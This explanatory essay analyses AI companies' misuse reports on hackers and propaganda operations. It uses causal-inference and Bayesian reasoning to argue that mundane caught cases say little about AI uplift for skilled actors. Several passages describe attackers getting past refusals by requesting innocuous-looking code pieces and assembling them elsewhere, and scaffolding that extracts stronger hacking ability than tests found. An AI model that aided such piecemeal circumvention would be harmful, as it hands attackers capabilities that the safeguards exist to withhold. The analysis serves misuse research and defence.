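# Actor skill and AI uplift in observed misuse cases

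## What did the misuse reports of 2024 and 2025 find, and what was concluded from them?

A misuse report is a public document in which an AI company describes people it has caught using its models to do harm, for instance to break into computer networks, defraud people or spread covert propaganda. The first two were companion posts published on 14 February 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published regular updates since, and Google and Anthropic, which also develop large models, have issued their own reports. The cases these companies have made public form the misuse record. Through most of 2025, the recorded uses were routine. Attackers used chatbots to write phishing emails (messages that trick the recipient into giving up a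 password or opening a harmful file), find bugs in their code and translate text.

Two explanations fit a record like that. The models may have had little to offer an attacker, or the people the companies caught may have lacked the skill to get more out of them. A more capable group using the same tools would do no better in the first case but might do much better in the second.

### Uplift, actor skill and novel capability

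Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with an AI model and what the same actor would achieve without it. Suppose a tourist has to write to a Spanish hotel about a lost suitcase, which takes five minutes with a chatbot but would take an hour with a phrasebook and result in several mistakes. The uplift is the time saved and the mistakes avoided. The letter itself doesn't count as uplift because the tourist would have written one anyway.

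Actor skill, which the companies usually call sophistication, is the technical ability, resources and organisation that an actor has before using AI. For example, a tourist who studied Spanish for ten years can write a better letter in Spanish before using a chatbot than one who can only order coffee, and there is no reason to expect the chatbot to help them equally.

A novel capability is something the actor can do with the model but could not do before. If the tourist who can only order coffee could use a model to argue with the hotel by telephone in real time, that would be a novel capability, because a phrasebook doesn't make it possible. To judge this in hacking cases, OpenAI asks whether the model gave the actors anything beyond what they could have found in "multiple publicly available resources", a phrase that appears in its *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) and recurs in later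 reports. This test compares the model's help with what anyone could find in public, which may differ from what these particular actors would have managed. Someone who cannot follow a public tutorial may gain a good deal from a model that walks them through it, and the case would still count as showing no novel capability.

Nearly all the cases in the reports from 2024 and most of 2025 are mundane, meaning that AI made familiar work faster or cheaper but gave the actor no new capability.

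### How the companies find and describe cases

Threat intelligence teams, which normally track hacking groups, investigate the cases, often starting from groups they already know. Microsoft was following more than 300 threat actors in early 2024. It gathered signs of AI use from infrastructure it had already tied to some of them and passed the leads to OpenAI, which closed the accounts. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) likewise examined how known government-backed groups had used Gemini, its chatbot. Other cases begin with a tip. OpenAI found one suspected Chinese group after an outside source warned that the group was sending phishing emails to OpenAI's staff. Companies also find cases through their own monitoring, which is how OpenAI caught a Russian-speaking malware developer who had been opening a new ChatGPT account for every small improvement to the code.

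OpenAI writes up its cases in a fixed format, adapted from one that analysts of online propaganda use. It covers who the actor appears to be, how they behaved, what the model produced for them ("completions") and what impact followed. Impact is hard to assess because investigators can read the conversation with the model but seldom see what came of it. For propaganda, OpenAI looks up the posts, counts followers and shares, and rates the campaign from one to six on a published scale of how far such material spreads. Hacking cases have no comparable score, and analysts judge them from the prompts and answers, together with whatever outside security firms have reported about the same group.

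### The verdicts, February 2024 to October 2025

The February 2024 posts covered five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft reported that it and OpenAI had not yet seen "particularly novel or unique AI-enabled attack or abuse techniques". OpenAI worded its own finding as a claim about its models, which it said offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". Three months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) similarly reported "no significant audience increase due to our services" for propaganda operations.

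OpenAI disrupted more than 20 operations between January and October 2024. It wrote that threat actors were still experimenting, but that it had seen no evidence of "meaningful breakthroughs in their ability to create substantially new malware" or to build viral audiences.

Google's report followed in January 2025 and drew on Gemini use by government-backed groups from more than 20 countries. Google found that the groups were achieving "productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". It compared generative AI's role for skilled actors to that of the ready-made attack toolkits they already use, and described it as a learning aid that helps less skilled actors build tools sooner.

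OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) judged each case separately. It reported "no evidence that access to our models provided these actors with novel capabilities" for two Chinese groups known to the security industry as Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda. The Russian-speaking developer who used many accounts had malware that could steal passwords and give its operator remote access, features that OpenAI judged "not particularly novel".

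OpenAI's October 2025 update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, looked back on more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024. In the cyber cases it described, OpenAI found "no evidence of new tactics" and no sign that its models had given threat actors novel offensive capabilities.

These statements sound alike but rule out different things. A gang that carries out a well-documented attack for the first time, with a chatbot's help, has gained a capability even though the technique is not new. Microsoft's wording of February 2024 would leave out that case.

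The 2026 record looks different from these earlier findings. Google (2025) was already describing a move beyond productivity gains in November 2025. In its February 2026 report, Google still saw no breakthrough capabilities among state-backed groups, but it has since reported the first exploit for a previously unknown software flaw that it believes an attacker developed with AI.

### A typical case

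OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a mundane case from the October 2025 update, a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users worked in Chinese and which overlapped with hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already reported. At least one email address used to register an account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. The targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and organisations tied to ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party.

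They used the model to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, typically short, polite notes from an invented academic or conference organiser, and to adjust the tone and regional vocabulary. They also used it to help write and repair malware, including the part that lets an operator send commands to an infected machine, and to explain how to set up scanning tools that anyone can download. OpenAI said the benefit was in "linguistic fluency, localization, and persistence", meaning fewer language errors and quicker fixes when something broke.

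OpenAI called the development work consistent with a "technically competent but unsophisticated actor". Its reasons were that the operators discussed the finer points of encrypting their traffic but protected it with a single fixed key, and polished the wording of their emails but left implausible contact details in the signatures. The case study therefore describes a modest gain from AI and an actor of modest skill, but it doesn't show which explains the other.

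OpenAI's account of this cluster doesn't list any specific requests that the model refused. In the summary of the full update, OpenAI writes that the models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" and that most of the activity consisted of requests that were innocuous in themselves, which it places in a "gray zone". OpenAI does describe refused requests in a neighbouring case, in which Russian-speaking criminals asked for an exploit and for a keylogger, a program that records what a victim types. The criminals then asked for building blocks that had legitimate uses and, OpenAI thinks, assembled them elsewhere.

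This affects how to interpret the whole record. When a refusal leads an attacker to request a product in harmless-looking pieces, investigators later see those pieces in the conversation, whatever the assembled product can do. In TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, made the related point about Google's report that attackers have ample room to generate code that streamlines their work without tripping a safeguard. The operators in the phishing cluster had also looked into automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose use OpenAI could not see. OpenAI could not establish whether they went ahead.

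### From the record to a conclusion about the models

Many readers took the verdicts as evidence about AI itself. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. The actors whom the companies caught gained little from the models.
2. Those actors are representative of everyone who uses, or could use, the models to do harm.
3. So the models offer attackers little.

The companies assert premise 1, or something close to it. Strictly, they deny only novelty, and an actor can become much faster without gaining anything novel. Google wrote that generative AI lets threat actors "move faster and at higher volume". Whether that is a small gain depends on the actor's line of work. A fraud ring that sends messages in bulk may care more about volume than about new techniques. Investigators also have a limited view of results. In the October 2025 case of the Russian-speaking criminals, OpenAI noted that it was "not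 able to independently verify any off-platform activity".

None of the reports asserts Premise 2, and several contain warnings against it. Microsoft called its five profiles "a sample of observed activity", chosen because they best represented the techniques that defenders would need to track. OpenAI also described its October 2024 cases as a sample, meant to illustrate variety, and in June 2025 it reminded readers that it was "only one part of the world of AI". Michael Flossman, who leads threat intelligence engineering at OpenAI, limited his claim to disrupted cases when he briefed reporters on the October 2025 update. "Across every case that we disrupted", he said in remarks quoted in the news story *Evolution not revolution*, the team saw "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities".

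Readers of these reports assume, mostly without saying so, that the detected operations are representative of the rest. In October 2024 CyberScoop, a computer security news site, used the twenty-odd operations OpenAI reported to judge "the technology's overall impact", which it considered well short of game-changing. Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024) was more guarded and called the impact modest "at least for this year's election". Even that is a large inference, because OpenAI had disrupted only four networks with any election content that year, and undetected networks aren't included in any count.

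Company executives drew the same inference. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence work, restated the company's January verdict in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025) and immediately added that much of the current discussion "can feel overly alarmist". Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, concluded from the same findings that "the defenders are still ahead", though he added "for now".

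Premise 2 has some outside support. Sergey Shykevich of the security firm Check Point and Delamotte both told TechTarget that Google's findings matched what they had seen. Security firms study attacks and malware as well as chatbot conversations, so their agreement is some evidence for the premise, but that evidence still comes only from attackers whom somebody noticed.

Some of the reports support the conclusion in line 3 with tests of the models themselves, which do not require premise 2. When OpenAI wrote in February 2024 that its models offered only limited help, it cited earlier tests in which outside security experts found that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, could do little that freely available tools could not. In October 2024 OpenAI again presented its reading of the cases alongside its own assessment of a model, this time GPT-4o, which it did not regard as materially advancing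 the exploitation of real software flaws. Such a test does not depend on who was caught, so it is better evidence about a model than any number of banned accounts, but its result applies only to the model tested. The summary of the October 2025 update gives the verdict on the cases without citing a comparable test. Google also cited none alongside its general judgment of January 2025 that current models "on their own are unlikely to enable breakthrough capabilities".

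### Three conclusions that are easy to run together

"AI adds little" can mean that the actors in the record got little uplift, that no actor could get much, or that the model itself has little capability for harm. If a model has little capability, nobody can get much uplift from it, and if nobody can, the actors the companies caught did not either. The reverse does not follow, so the popular inference from little uplift among caught actors to little capability in the model is invalid.

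It can fail at either step. Weak actors may gain little from a tool that would help a strong one, in which case the record is accurate for the people it covers but misleading as a guide to others. A capable model may also yield little to anyone because of safeguards such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Google wrote that Gemini's safety measures had restricted content "that would enhance adversary capabilities as observed in this dataset". If so, the January 2025 verdict describes Gemini with its safeguards working, and is a poor guide to what the same model would do for someone who got around them. OpenAI likewise reported in October 2025 that its models added nothing novel and that they consistently refused malicious requests. Both statements may well be true, but the record is weaker evidence of the models' limits to the extent that refusals explain why the observed misuse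 was mundane.

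## Why can a single caught case not show how much the AI contributed?

When a company catches someone misusing its model, its investigators can't see how the same person would have fared without it. Calculating uplift requires both outcomes, and even a thorough misuse report contains only one.

### Uplift as a difference between two outcomes

Statisticians handle this kind of problem by giving each person two possible outcomes, a notation that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, traced to the work of Donald Rubin. Applied to misuse, s stands for the actor's skill and Y for whatever the actor achieves, for example the number of companies an intruder gets into in a month. Y(s,1) is the result that an actor of skill s gets with AI, and Y(s,0) is the result that the same actor would get in the same month without it. Uplift is then:

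U(s) = Y(s,1) − Y(s,0)

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several other meanings of "uplift". The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word for what bad actors could do with AI, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. Uplift figures from different organisations may therefore measure different things.

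Nobody can observe the same actor's outcome in the same month both with AI and without it. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and illustrated it with a child who spends fourth grade on a new arithmetic programme. The child cannot also spend that year on the standard programme, so nobody can see what difference the new one made. The misuse record includes only actors who used AI, so it contains values of Y(s,1) and none of Y(s,0).

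Holland described two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that usually can't be tested. One is to assume that things stay the same over time. Most people conclude that a switch turned on the light because the room was dark a moment earlier and they have no reason to think it would have lit up by itself. An analyst can reason the same way about a hacking group that security firms tracked for years before it started using AI, as long as the group didn't also hire better people or move on to easier targets in the meantime. The analyst can't make this comparison for a new account with no known history. The other way is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on one individual, by giving AI to some people and withholding it from others.

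An average still doesn't settle an individual case. Dawid and Musio (*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, 2021) discuss a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that the drug can cause diabetes and, separately, that it had caused theirs. The court was willing to consider the general claim for the highest dose, but found that the women chosen as test cases had not shown that the drug caused their own diabetes.

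An invented example shows why the claim about an individual is harder to establish. Suppose a trial finds that 30 out of 100 beginners complete a task with AI and 10 out of 100 complete it without. If everyone who can do the task alone can also do it with AI, then 10 of the 30 would have succeeded anyway, and AI made the difference for the other 20, or two thirds. But the trial would give the same results if AI confused everyone who could have succeeded alone so that they failed, in which case it made the difference for all 30. The probability that AI was decisive for any one beginner who succeeded with it is therefore between two thirds and one. Dawid and Musio call such a range an interval of ambiguity and show that knowing more about how the outcome came about can narrow it but doesn't generally reduce it to a single value.

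### One result, several explanations

Suppose a misuse report describes someone who used a chatbot while breaking into six small companies in a month. The person could be an experienced intruder who had the chatbot translate some notes and would have broken into all six anyway, or a beginner who would have broken into only one without it. The uplift is zero in the first case and five companies in the second, but the report would describe the same six break-ins either way.

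Suppose the report describes a beginner who used a model to break into one company, and the investigators somehow know that this person would have broken into one without it. The uplift for this actor is then zero, but the investigators still don't know how much the model would help anyone else. It may help nobody, or it may let an experienced intruder break into twenty companies instead of six, even though a beginner can't get it to work.

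| Result in the report | Possible explanation | Same actor without AI | Uplift for this actor | Uplift for an expert with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 companies | Expert, unhelpful model | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 companies | Beginner, helpful model | 1 | 5 | Unknown |
| 1 company | Beginner, unhelpful model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 company | Beginner, model that only experts can exploit | 1 | 0 | 14 |

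The bottom two rows matter most for the mundane record, because they are the two explanations of it in miniature.

A poor result can also hide an important contribution from AI, as when someone who would never have attempted a break-in without a chatbot manages one. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that over 100 experts helped produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that some of the people who steal data and passwords would be unlikely to launch their attacks without AI. Uplift can also be negative. For example, an intruder who would have broken into three companies might waste two weeks on faulty code from the model and break into only one.

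Knowing the actor's skill independently would help, but investigators often have to judge it from the conversation with the model, which already reflects the model's help. A beginner whose code the model has repaired looks more skilled than he is. In October 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who made many requests that required deep knowledge of Windows, but also asked for help with routine tasks such as generating passwords in bulk or automating job applications. The developer could have been a capable programmer handing off dull work, or a less capable one who had picked up the right vocabulary from the model's earlier answers.

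Some reports also estimate how much of the work the AI did, which is a different quantity from uplift. Bengio and colleagues mention a case, reported by an AI developer in November 2025, in which attackers used the company's models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion. The attackers might have completed the same intrusion without AI. In that case, the AI's contribution was the time it saved them, which can't be estimated without knowing how long the work would otherwise have taken.

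### What else goes into the result

The 1 in Y(s,1) means "with AI", which covers many different situations. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, calls these versions of treatment and warns that an effect measured under one mix of versions may not hold under another. Four things vary from case to case in the misuse record. Each can change the result, either because a newer model's underlying ability is different or even though the model's ability is the same.

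An actor can only ask for help they think of. Someone who asks a model to correct the grammar in a phishing email gets a corrected email, and the conversation does not show what else the model could have done. In the phishing case from October 2025, OpenAI observed that the actors put "a primary value on speed and localization rather than new offensive capability". This is good evidence of what the actors wanted, but much weaker evidence of what the model could have done for them.

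The actor also has to set the model up well. A model that can run tools, check its own work and retry after a failure can often do things that it can't do in a chat window. Even professional testers struggle with this setup. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) use the term "capability elicitation problem" for the fact that when testers fail to get a model to do something, they can't be sure that a better prompt or an extra tool wouldn't have worked. They mention research in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved the answers. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have used scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work in steps and use tools, to get stronger hacking performance from some models than pre-release tests had measured. If specialists miss capabilities, a criminal who pastes error messages into a chatbot is probably using even less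 of what the model can do.

An attacker's results depend on which model was available at the time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A case from early 2025 is therefore evidence about a weaker tool than attackers had a year later. Cases are also often published some time after they happen.

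Finally, the result depends on what the safeguards blocked. The Russian-speaking developer used a model that refused some of his requests, so his case doesn't show what he could have achieved without those refusals. Goldstein and Sastry point out that bad actors may have access to a version without guardrails, so they recommend testing different variants of a model.

A skilled actor tends to have a higher Y(s,0) but may also get more out of the model, because knowing what to ask, how to set the model up and how to get around a refusal all depend partly on skill. Whether uplift grows or shrinks with skill depends on which of these effects is larger, and measuring that takes experiments with people at different skill levels.

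### Confounding, selection and skill-dependence

Actor skill, which is commonly said to "confound" the misuse record, causes three different problems, and fixing one does not fix the others.

Confounding is the mixing of two causes, here skill and AI, so that nobody can credit the outcome to either. It typically arises from a common cause. In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) give the example that people who carry matches get lung cancer more often than people who don't. The matches are harmless, but smokers carry them. Similarly, if well-organised gangs take up AI sooner than disorganised ones, gangs that use AI will steal more than gangs that don't, even if the AI contributes nothing. The remedy is to compare similar actors, either by assigning AI at random or by measuring skill before anyone uses the model and comparing actors at the same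 level. Dawid and Musio describe a doctor who gives one of two drugs mainly to sicker patients. A statistician can correct for this, but only with data on how sick the patients were and some knowledge of how the doctor chose.

Hernán and colleagues define selection bias as what happens when researchers look only at cases that share a common effect. In one of their examples, two unrelated diseases can appear related among hospital patients, because either may be the reason a patient is there. Something similar could happen with banned accounts. Suppose a company catches some users because they are careless and others because they use the model so heavily that they set off its monitoring, but misses careful, light users. The careful users it catches will then tend to be heavy users, and an analyst could conclude that skilled attackers rely on AI more than clumsy ones do, even if this is untrue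 of attackers in general. More cases from the same monitoring system won't correct the error. The analyst needs to know how likely each kind of actor was to be caught, or to find cases by some other route.

If AI helps experts more than beginners, or the reverse, then U(s) takes different values for different s, and even a study free of errors from confounding and selection would find this difference. Epidemiologists call this effect modification. *Causal Inference* illustrates it with an invented set of twenty patients, some of whom receive a heart transplant. The transplant doubles the risk of high blood pressure for patients who are not in critical condition and halves it for those who are. For the whole group it multiplies the risk by 0.8, and for the patients who didn't get a transplant it would have made no difference on average. All four figures are correct because each describes a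 different set of people. A study should report the effect separately for each level of skill, because adjusting for skill to get a single average would hide the differences between levels.

The remedies don't substitute for one another. A flawless randomised trial on beginners would have no confounding, but it wouldn't show how much AI helps experts. If a company somehow identified every malicious user of its model, it would solve the selection problem among its own users, but it still wouldn't know what any of them would have done without AI.

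Sorting the recorded cases by skill doesn't solve this problem either. *Causal Inference* notes that nobody can compute an effect within a group that contains only treated people, and every skill group in the misuse record contains only people who used AI. An analyst can compare what skilled and unskilled users achieved with AI, which is Y(s,1) at different values of s. To compare uplift, the analyst also needs an outside estimate of what each group would have achieved without AI.

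### "They could have done it with public tools"

Companies fill in the missing baseline with their analysts' judgement. In the phishing case, for example, OpenAI judged that the model's outputs hadn't gone beyond "well-documented public techniques". These judgements help defenders, who need to know whether they are facing a new kind of attack, but they have a weakness as a measure of uplift that is easiest to see in the notation.

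Let P be the best result that public tools and instructions allow for someone who can make full use of them. A verdict of "nothing beyond public techniques" then means that Y(s,1) is no greater than P. Subtracting Y(s,0) from both sides gives:

U(s) ≤ P − Y(s,0)

So the verdict does set an upper limit on uplift, but that limit depends on how far the actor was from making full use of public tools. Suppose that P is six companies a month in the invented example. The experienced intruder already manages six, so the limit is zero and the verdict rules out any uplift. The beginner would have managed one, so the limit is five, and a gain from one company to six would still be judged nothing new. The test is weakest for unskilled actors, and OpenAI had judged the people in its phishing case unsophisticated.

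Whether a task "could be done" also depends on who is attempting it. For hacking, Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing a model's help against specialised software, a single person using that software, or a large team using it, depending on the threat. A task that is routine for the team may be too hard for the single person, so a model that adds nothing for the team may help that person a great deal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly suggests describing the actor, the motive and the resources before trying to define uplift. For a lone, unskilled person with little money, it proposes measuring whether that person can complete the procedure with limited supplies and no new equipment. The same measure would make little sense for a well-funded laboratory.

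The operators in the phishing case wanted polite emails in Japanese, which they could have got without AI by hiring a translator. But a translator would have to be paid, would take a day or two and might talk to the police. Goldstein and Sastry list cost, reliability and ease of use among the factors that determine whether a bad actor finds a tool worth using. All of these can change a great deal while the finished email stays the same. To include them, an analyst has to set a budget and a deadline and ask what the actor could have achieved within both.

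The public alternative is changing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now have AI built in and return some pages written by AI. People in the "no AI" group of an experiment may therefore get some help from AI unintentionally. Similarly, an analyst who judges in 2026 that an attacker could have found something with an ordinary search may be comparing one AI system with another.

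Leaving out the baseline can exaggerate the danger as easily as hide it. In 2023, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens with pandemic potential and explain how someone might make them. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press, but Goldstein and Sastry object that the students never checked whether the chatbot did better than Google. Later studies that did make a comparison had less clear results.

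### What observed use can establish

Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, then at OpenAI, divide the study of malicious use into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do a harmful task, which testers can check by trying to get it to do the task once. Performance is how well the system does the task, including how reliably, at what cost, and how much better than the alternatives. Observed use is whether people actually use the system for the task, as shown by company monitoring, journalists, outside investigators and incident databases.

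This scheme places uplift in the performance stage and the misuse record in the observed use stage. Inferring low uplift from mundane cases therefore uses evidence from one stage to answer a question about another.

Observed use is still the best evidence of who is misusing a system, for what, and how often, which researchers tend to guess badly. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s American officials worried that publishing encryption source code would let the Soviets into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide, which no laboratory test of the software would have revealed.

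The two authors see three limits to this kind of evidence. Many malicious uses probably go undetected, and if those differ systematically from the detected ones, conclusions from the detected ones will be biased. Waiting to observe misuse also raises an ethical problem, because the people who may be harmed often have no say in whether a company releases the system. How people use today's system may not predict how they will use the next one, since new models can do more and may attract actors who ignored the old ones. The authors advise policymakers not to rely on any single stage.

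Bengio and colleagues reached a similar view of cyberattacks after another year and a half of incident reports. They found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations, but were uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. They wrote that incident and threat-intelligence reports "rarely allow for confident attribution" because a trend that seems to be caused by AI may have an unrelated cause. Even a rise in recorded attacks may only mean that defenders have become better at noticing them.

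They did, however, judge AI's contribution to particular kinds of attack. They thought AI was very likely to have contributed to the increase in phishing, because it can easily write convincing messages and several sources had seen attackers use it for that. They thought its contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably secondary to other factors, although one security company had found that the volume of data taken in attacks by ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7%. They thought AI had played some part in the development of new attacks, but could not tell whether it had enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own level of sophistication.

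## How much should a report with no novel cases change our estimate?

A misuse report may list dozens of mundane cases. How much more evidence they provide than a single case depends on how many of the actors could have got more out of the model.

Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a model, and that 900 are weak actors and 100 are skilled. Assume also that skilled actors leave fewer traces, so the company catches 20% of the weak actors but only 1% of the skilled ones. On average, it catches 180 weak actors and one skilled actor. Investigators review all 181 cases and find that the model gave none of these people a new capability.

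### One report, two possible worlds

We want to know how well the company's report lets us distinguish between two hypothetical worlds. In the "no-gain" world, the model gives nobody a new capability. In the "skilled-gain" world, it gives one to 40% of the skilled actors and to none of the weak ones.

In the no-gain world there are no novel cases, so the chance of a report without any is 1. In the skilled-gain world, each skilled actor has a 40% chance of having gained a capability and a 1% chance of getting caught, so each has a 0.4% chance of appearing in the report as a novel case. The chance that none of the 100 skilled actors appears as one is 0.996^100, or about 0.67. A report with no novel cases is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely in the no-gain world as in the skilled-gain world.

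Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, a reader's new odds on the two worlds are their old odds multiplied by this ratio. A reader who thought the two worlds equally likely should now give the no-gain world a probability of 60%, and one who gave it 20% should go up to 27%.

If the company caught 20% of the skilled actors too, the chance of seeing no novel cases in a report from the skilled-gain world would fall to 0.92^100, or about 0.00024. A report with no novel cases would then favour the no-gain world by about 4,200 to 1.

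| Skilled actors caught | Chance of no novel case in the skilled-gain world | Ratio in favour of the no-gain world | Probability of the no-gain world, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.67 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2% | 0.45 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 5% | 0.13 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.017 | 59 to 1 | 98% |
| 20% | 0.00024 | 4,200 to 1 | 99.98% |

The 180 weak actors don't affect any of these figures, because weak actors gain nothing new in either world. Even if the company caught all 900 of them, the ratio would still be 1.5 to 1. If investigators can tell which of the people they caught are skilled, each skilled actor who gained nothing new multiplies the ratio by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. A report with no skilled actors doesn't change the odds. At a 1% detection rate, the company would publish such a report 37% of the time.

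The calculation also assumes that investigators recognise every novel case they catch and that the company publishes it. If only half of the novel cases were recognised and published, the 4,200 to 1 ratio would shrink to 59 to 1. Research on press coverage gives some reason to think that striking cases become known. *If it bleeps it leads?* examined coverage of operations that use zero-day exploits, which attack software flaws unknown to the software's maker. According to a summary, *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, these operations receive significantly more news stories. But that finding covers only operations that journalists have heard of, and a company may have legal or security reasons not to disclose a case.

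Several mundane reports are better evidence than one. Five reports like the first, each about a new set of 1,000 people, would together favour the no-gain world by about 7 to 1. But if the same skilled actors escape detection each time by the same method, the later reports add almost nothing.

Even good detection can miss a rare problem. If only 5% of the skilled actors gained a new capability, instead of 40%, a company that catches 20% of skilled actors would still have a 37% chance of finding no novel cases. Finding none would therefore favour the no-gain world by only 2.7 to 1. A single confirmed novel case would rule out the no-gain world, however poor the company's detection is.

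### What researchers learned from missing cyberattacks

Political scientists had a similar argument about cyberwar more than a decade ago. Brandon Valeriano collected media reports of cyber incidents between rival states and found 106 of them, mostly mild compared with the warnings in the press. He concluded, as Erik Gartzke had, that people were exaggerating the danger. Washington Monthly's *What's the Real Cybersecurity Risk* (2013) replied that such data were very likely biased because the incidents that become public may not be representative, a problem Valeriano acknowledged.

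Gartzke later worked on that problem with Gil Baram and Jelena Vićić in a 2023 conference paper, *What Lurks Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg?* Goldstein and Sastry cite the paper when they warn about undetected misuse. They also report its point that collecting more data may not help if the cases that stay secret differ from those that become public.

The invented population shows why. Suppose the company doubles its team of investigators without changing its methods, and then catches 360 weak actors and two skilled ones. The record looks twice as thorough, but the ratio rises only from 1.5 to 2.2.

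In *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, Oppenheimer (2024) uses the time attacks take to come to light to infer what unreported attacks are like. Some attacks are obvious at once, while others surface only after a long delay, and he argues that unreported attacks probably resemble the slow ones. He writes that researchers usually either ignore unreported attacks or argue that the reported ones represent them accurately.

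Oppenheimer applied this idea to attacks by or against the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, recording when each attack happened and when the media first reported it. The delay depended on whether the attacker was a state and on what the attack did, such as stealing information or making a service unavailable. He concluded that unreported attacks are least likely to be by non-state actors or to be attempts to knock a service offline. His results cast doubt on earlier findings that states show restraint in cyberspace, because a state that hides its attacks well can appear restrained.

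This supports the assumption that detection varies with the kind of actor, although state-backed groups aren't always skilled. It doesn't show how much detection varies among people who misuse chatbots, and the table depends heavily on that.

Some evidence also points to selection in the other direction. *A tale of two cybers*, a research article on commercial threat reporting, found that security firms prioritise sophisticated threats to prominent victims and neglect threats to civil society groups that can't pay for expensive protection. The firms publish only "a subset of the subset" of threats. AI companies often start from hacking groups that security firms have already described, so they may be better at catching well-known skilled groups than the 1% figure suggests. A finding of only mundane use would then be stronger evidence about those groups, but it would still reveal little about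 skilled actors whom nobody was tracking.

### Catching weak actors can also make uplift look too high

The record of a company that mostly catches weak actors understates what AI can do for attackers only if skilled actors gain more from AI than weak ones do.

Suppose that investigators could measure uplift, and that AI raises a weak actor's chance of success by 18 percentage points and a skilled actor's by 5. (These gains come from a real trial, but the population is still invented.) The average uplift is 17.9 points among the 181 people caught and 16.7 in the whole population, so the record overstates uplift. If weak actors instead gain 5 points and skilled actors 18, the average is 5.1 points among those caught and 6.3 in the population, so the record understates it.

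The size of the error is the same in both cases, and a short formula explains why:

error = (share of weak actors among those caught − share in the population) × (weak actors' gain − skilled actors' gain)

With these numbers, the shares are 99.4% and 90%, and the gains differ by 13 points, so the error is about 1.2 points up or down. If both groups gained equally, there would be no error, even if the company caught one group more often than the other.

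The error is only 1.2 points because weak actors make up most of both the population and the record, so even a badly skewed record can be fairly accurate about the average actor. But the estimate for skilled actors alone is off by almost the full 13 points.

If uplift falls with skill, AI helps the weak actors in the record of mundane cases most, and a small gain for them implies an even smaller one for more skilled actors. Dismissing the record because its actors are weak therefore requires a reason to think that skilled actors gain more.

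### Average uplift and added harm

The average counts every actor equally, but some do far more damage than others. Suppose each of the 1,000 actors attempts one attack, and a successful attack does 1 unit of damage if the actor is weak and 50 if the actor is skilled.

If weak actors gain 5 points and skilled actors gain 18, AI leads to 45 extra successful attacks by weak actors, which add 45 units of damage, and 18 by skilled actors, which add 900. Skilled actors then account for 95% of the added harm, but the report contains only one skilled actor.

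Now suppose AI raises weak actors' success rate by 18 percentage points and skilled actors' by only 5. Weak actors then have 162 extra successes and skilled actors have 5. But those 5 do 250 units of damage, while the 162 do 162 units, so skilled actors still cause about 61% of the added harm.

We can turn these totals into averages by weighting each person's uplift by the damage a success would do. The harm-weighted uplift is 16.0 points when skilled actors gain more and 7.0 points when weak actors do, while the averages among those caught are 5.1 and 17.9. The average among those caught is therefore much further from the harm-weighted figure than from the plain average, and it is too low in the first case and too high in the second. The factor of 50 is invented, and the gap would be smaller for a crime such as bulk fraud, where a skilled offender may do only slightly more damage than a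 weak one.

### What the data show without assumptions

All of these calculations use detection rates and gains that are made up. Economists have a method for working out what incomplete data can show when nobody knows anything about the missing part. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives a formula that needs only the observed cases and the share of cases that are missing. If G means that an actor gained a new capability, it becomes:

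P(G | caught) × P(caught) ≤ P(G) ≤ P(G | caught) × P(caught) + P(not caught)

The lower limit assumes that none of the uncaught actors gained a new capability, and the upper limit assumes that all of them did. In the example, the company caught 18.1% of the population, and none of those people gained one. The other 81.9% were not caught, so between 0% and 81.9% of the population gained a new capability. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, calls such limits worst-case bounds because they give the widest range that fits the data.

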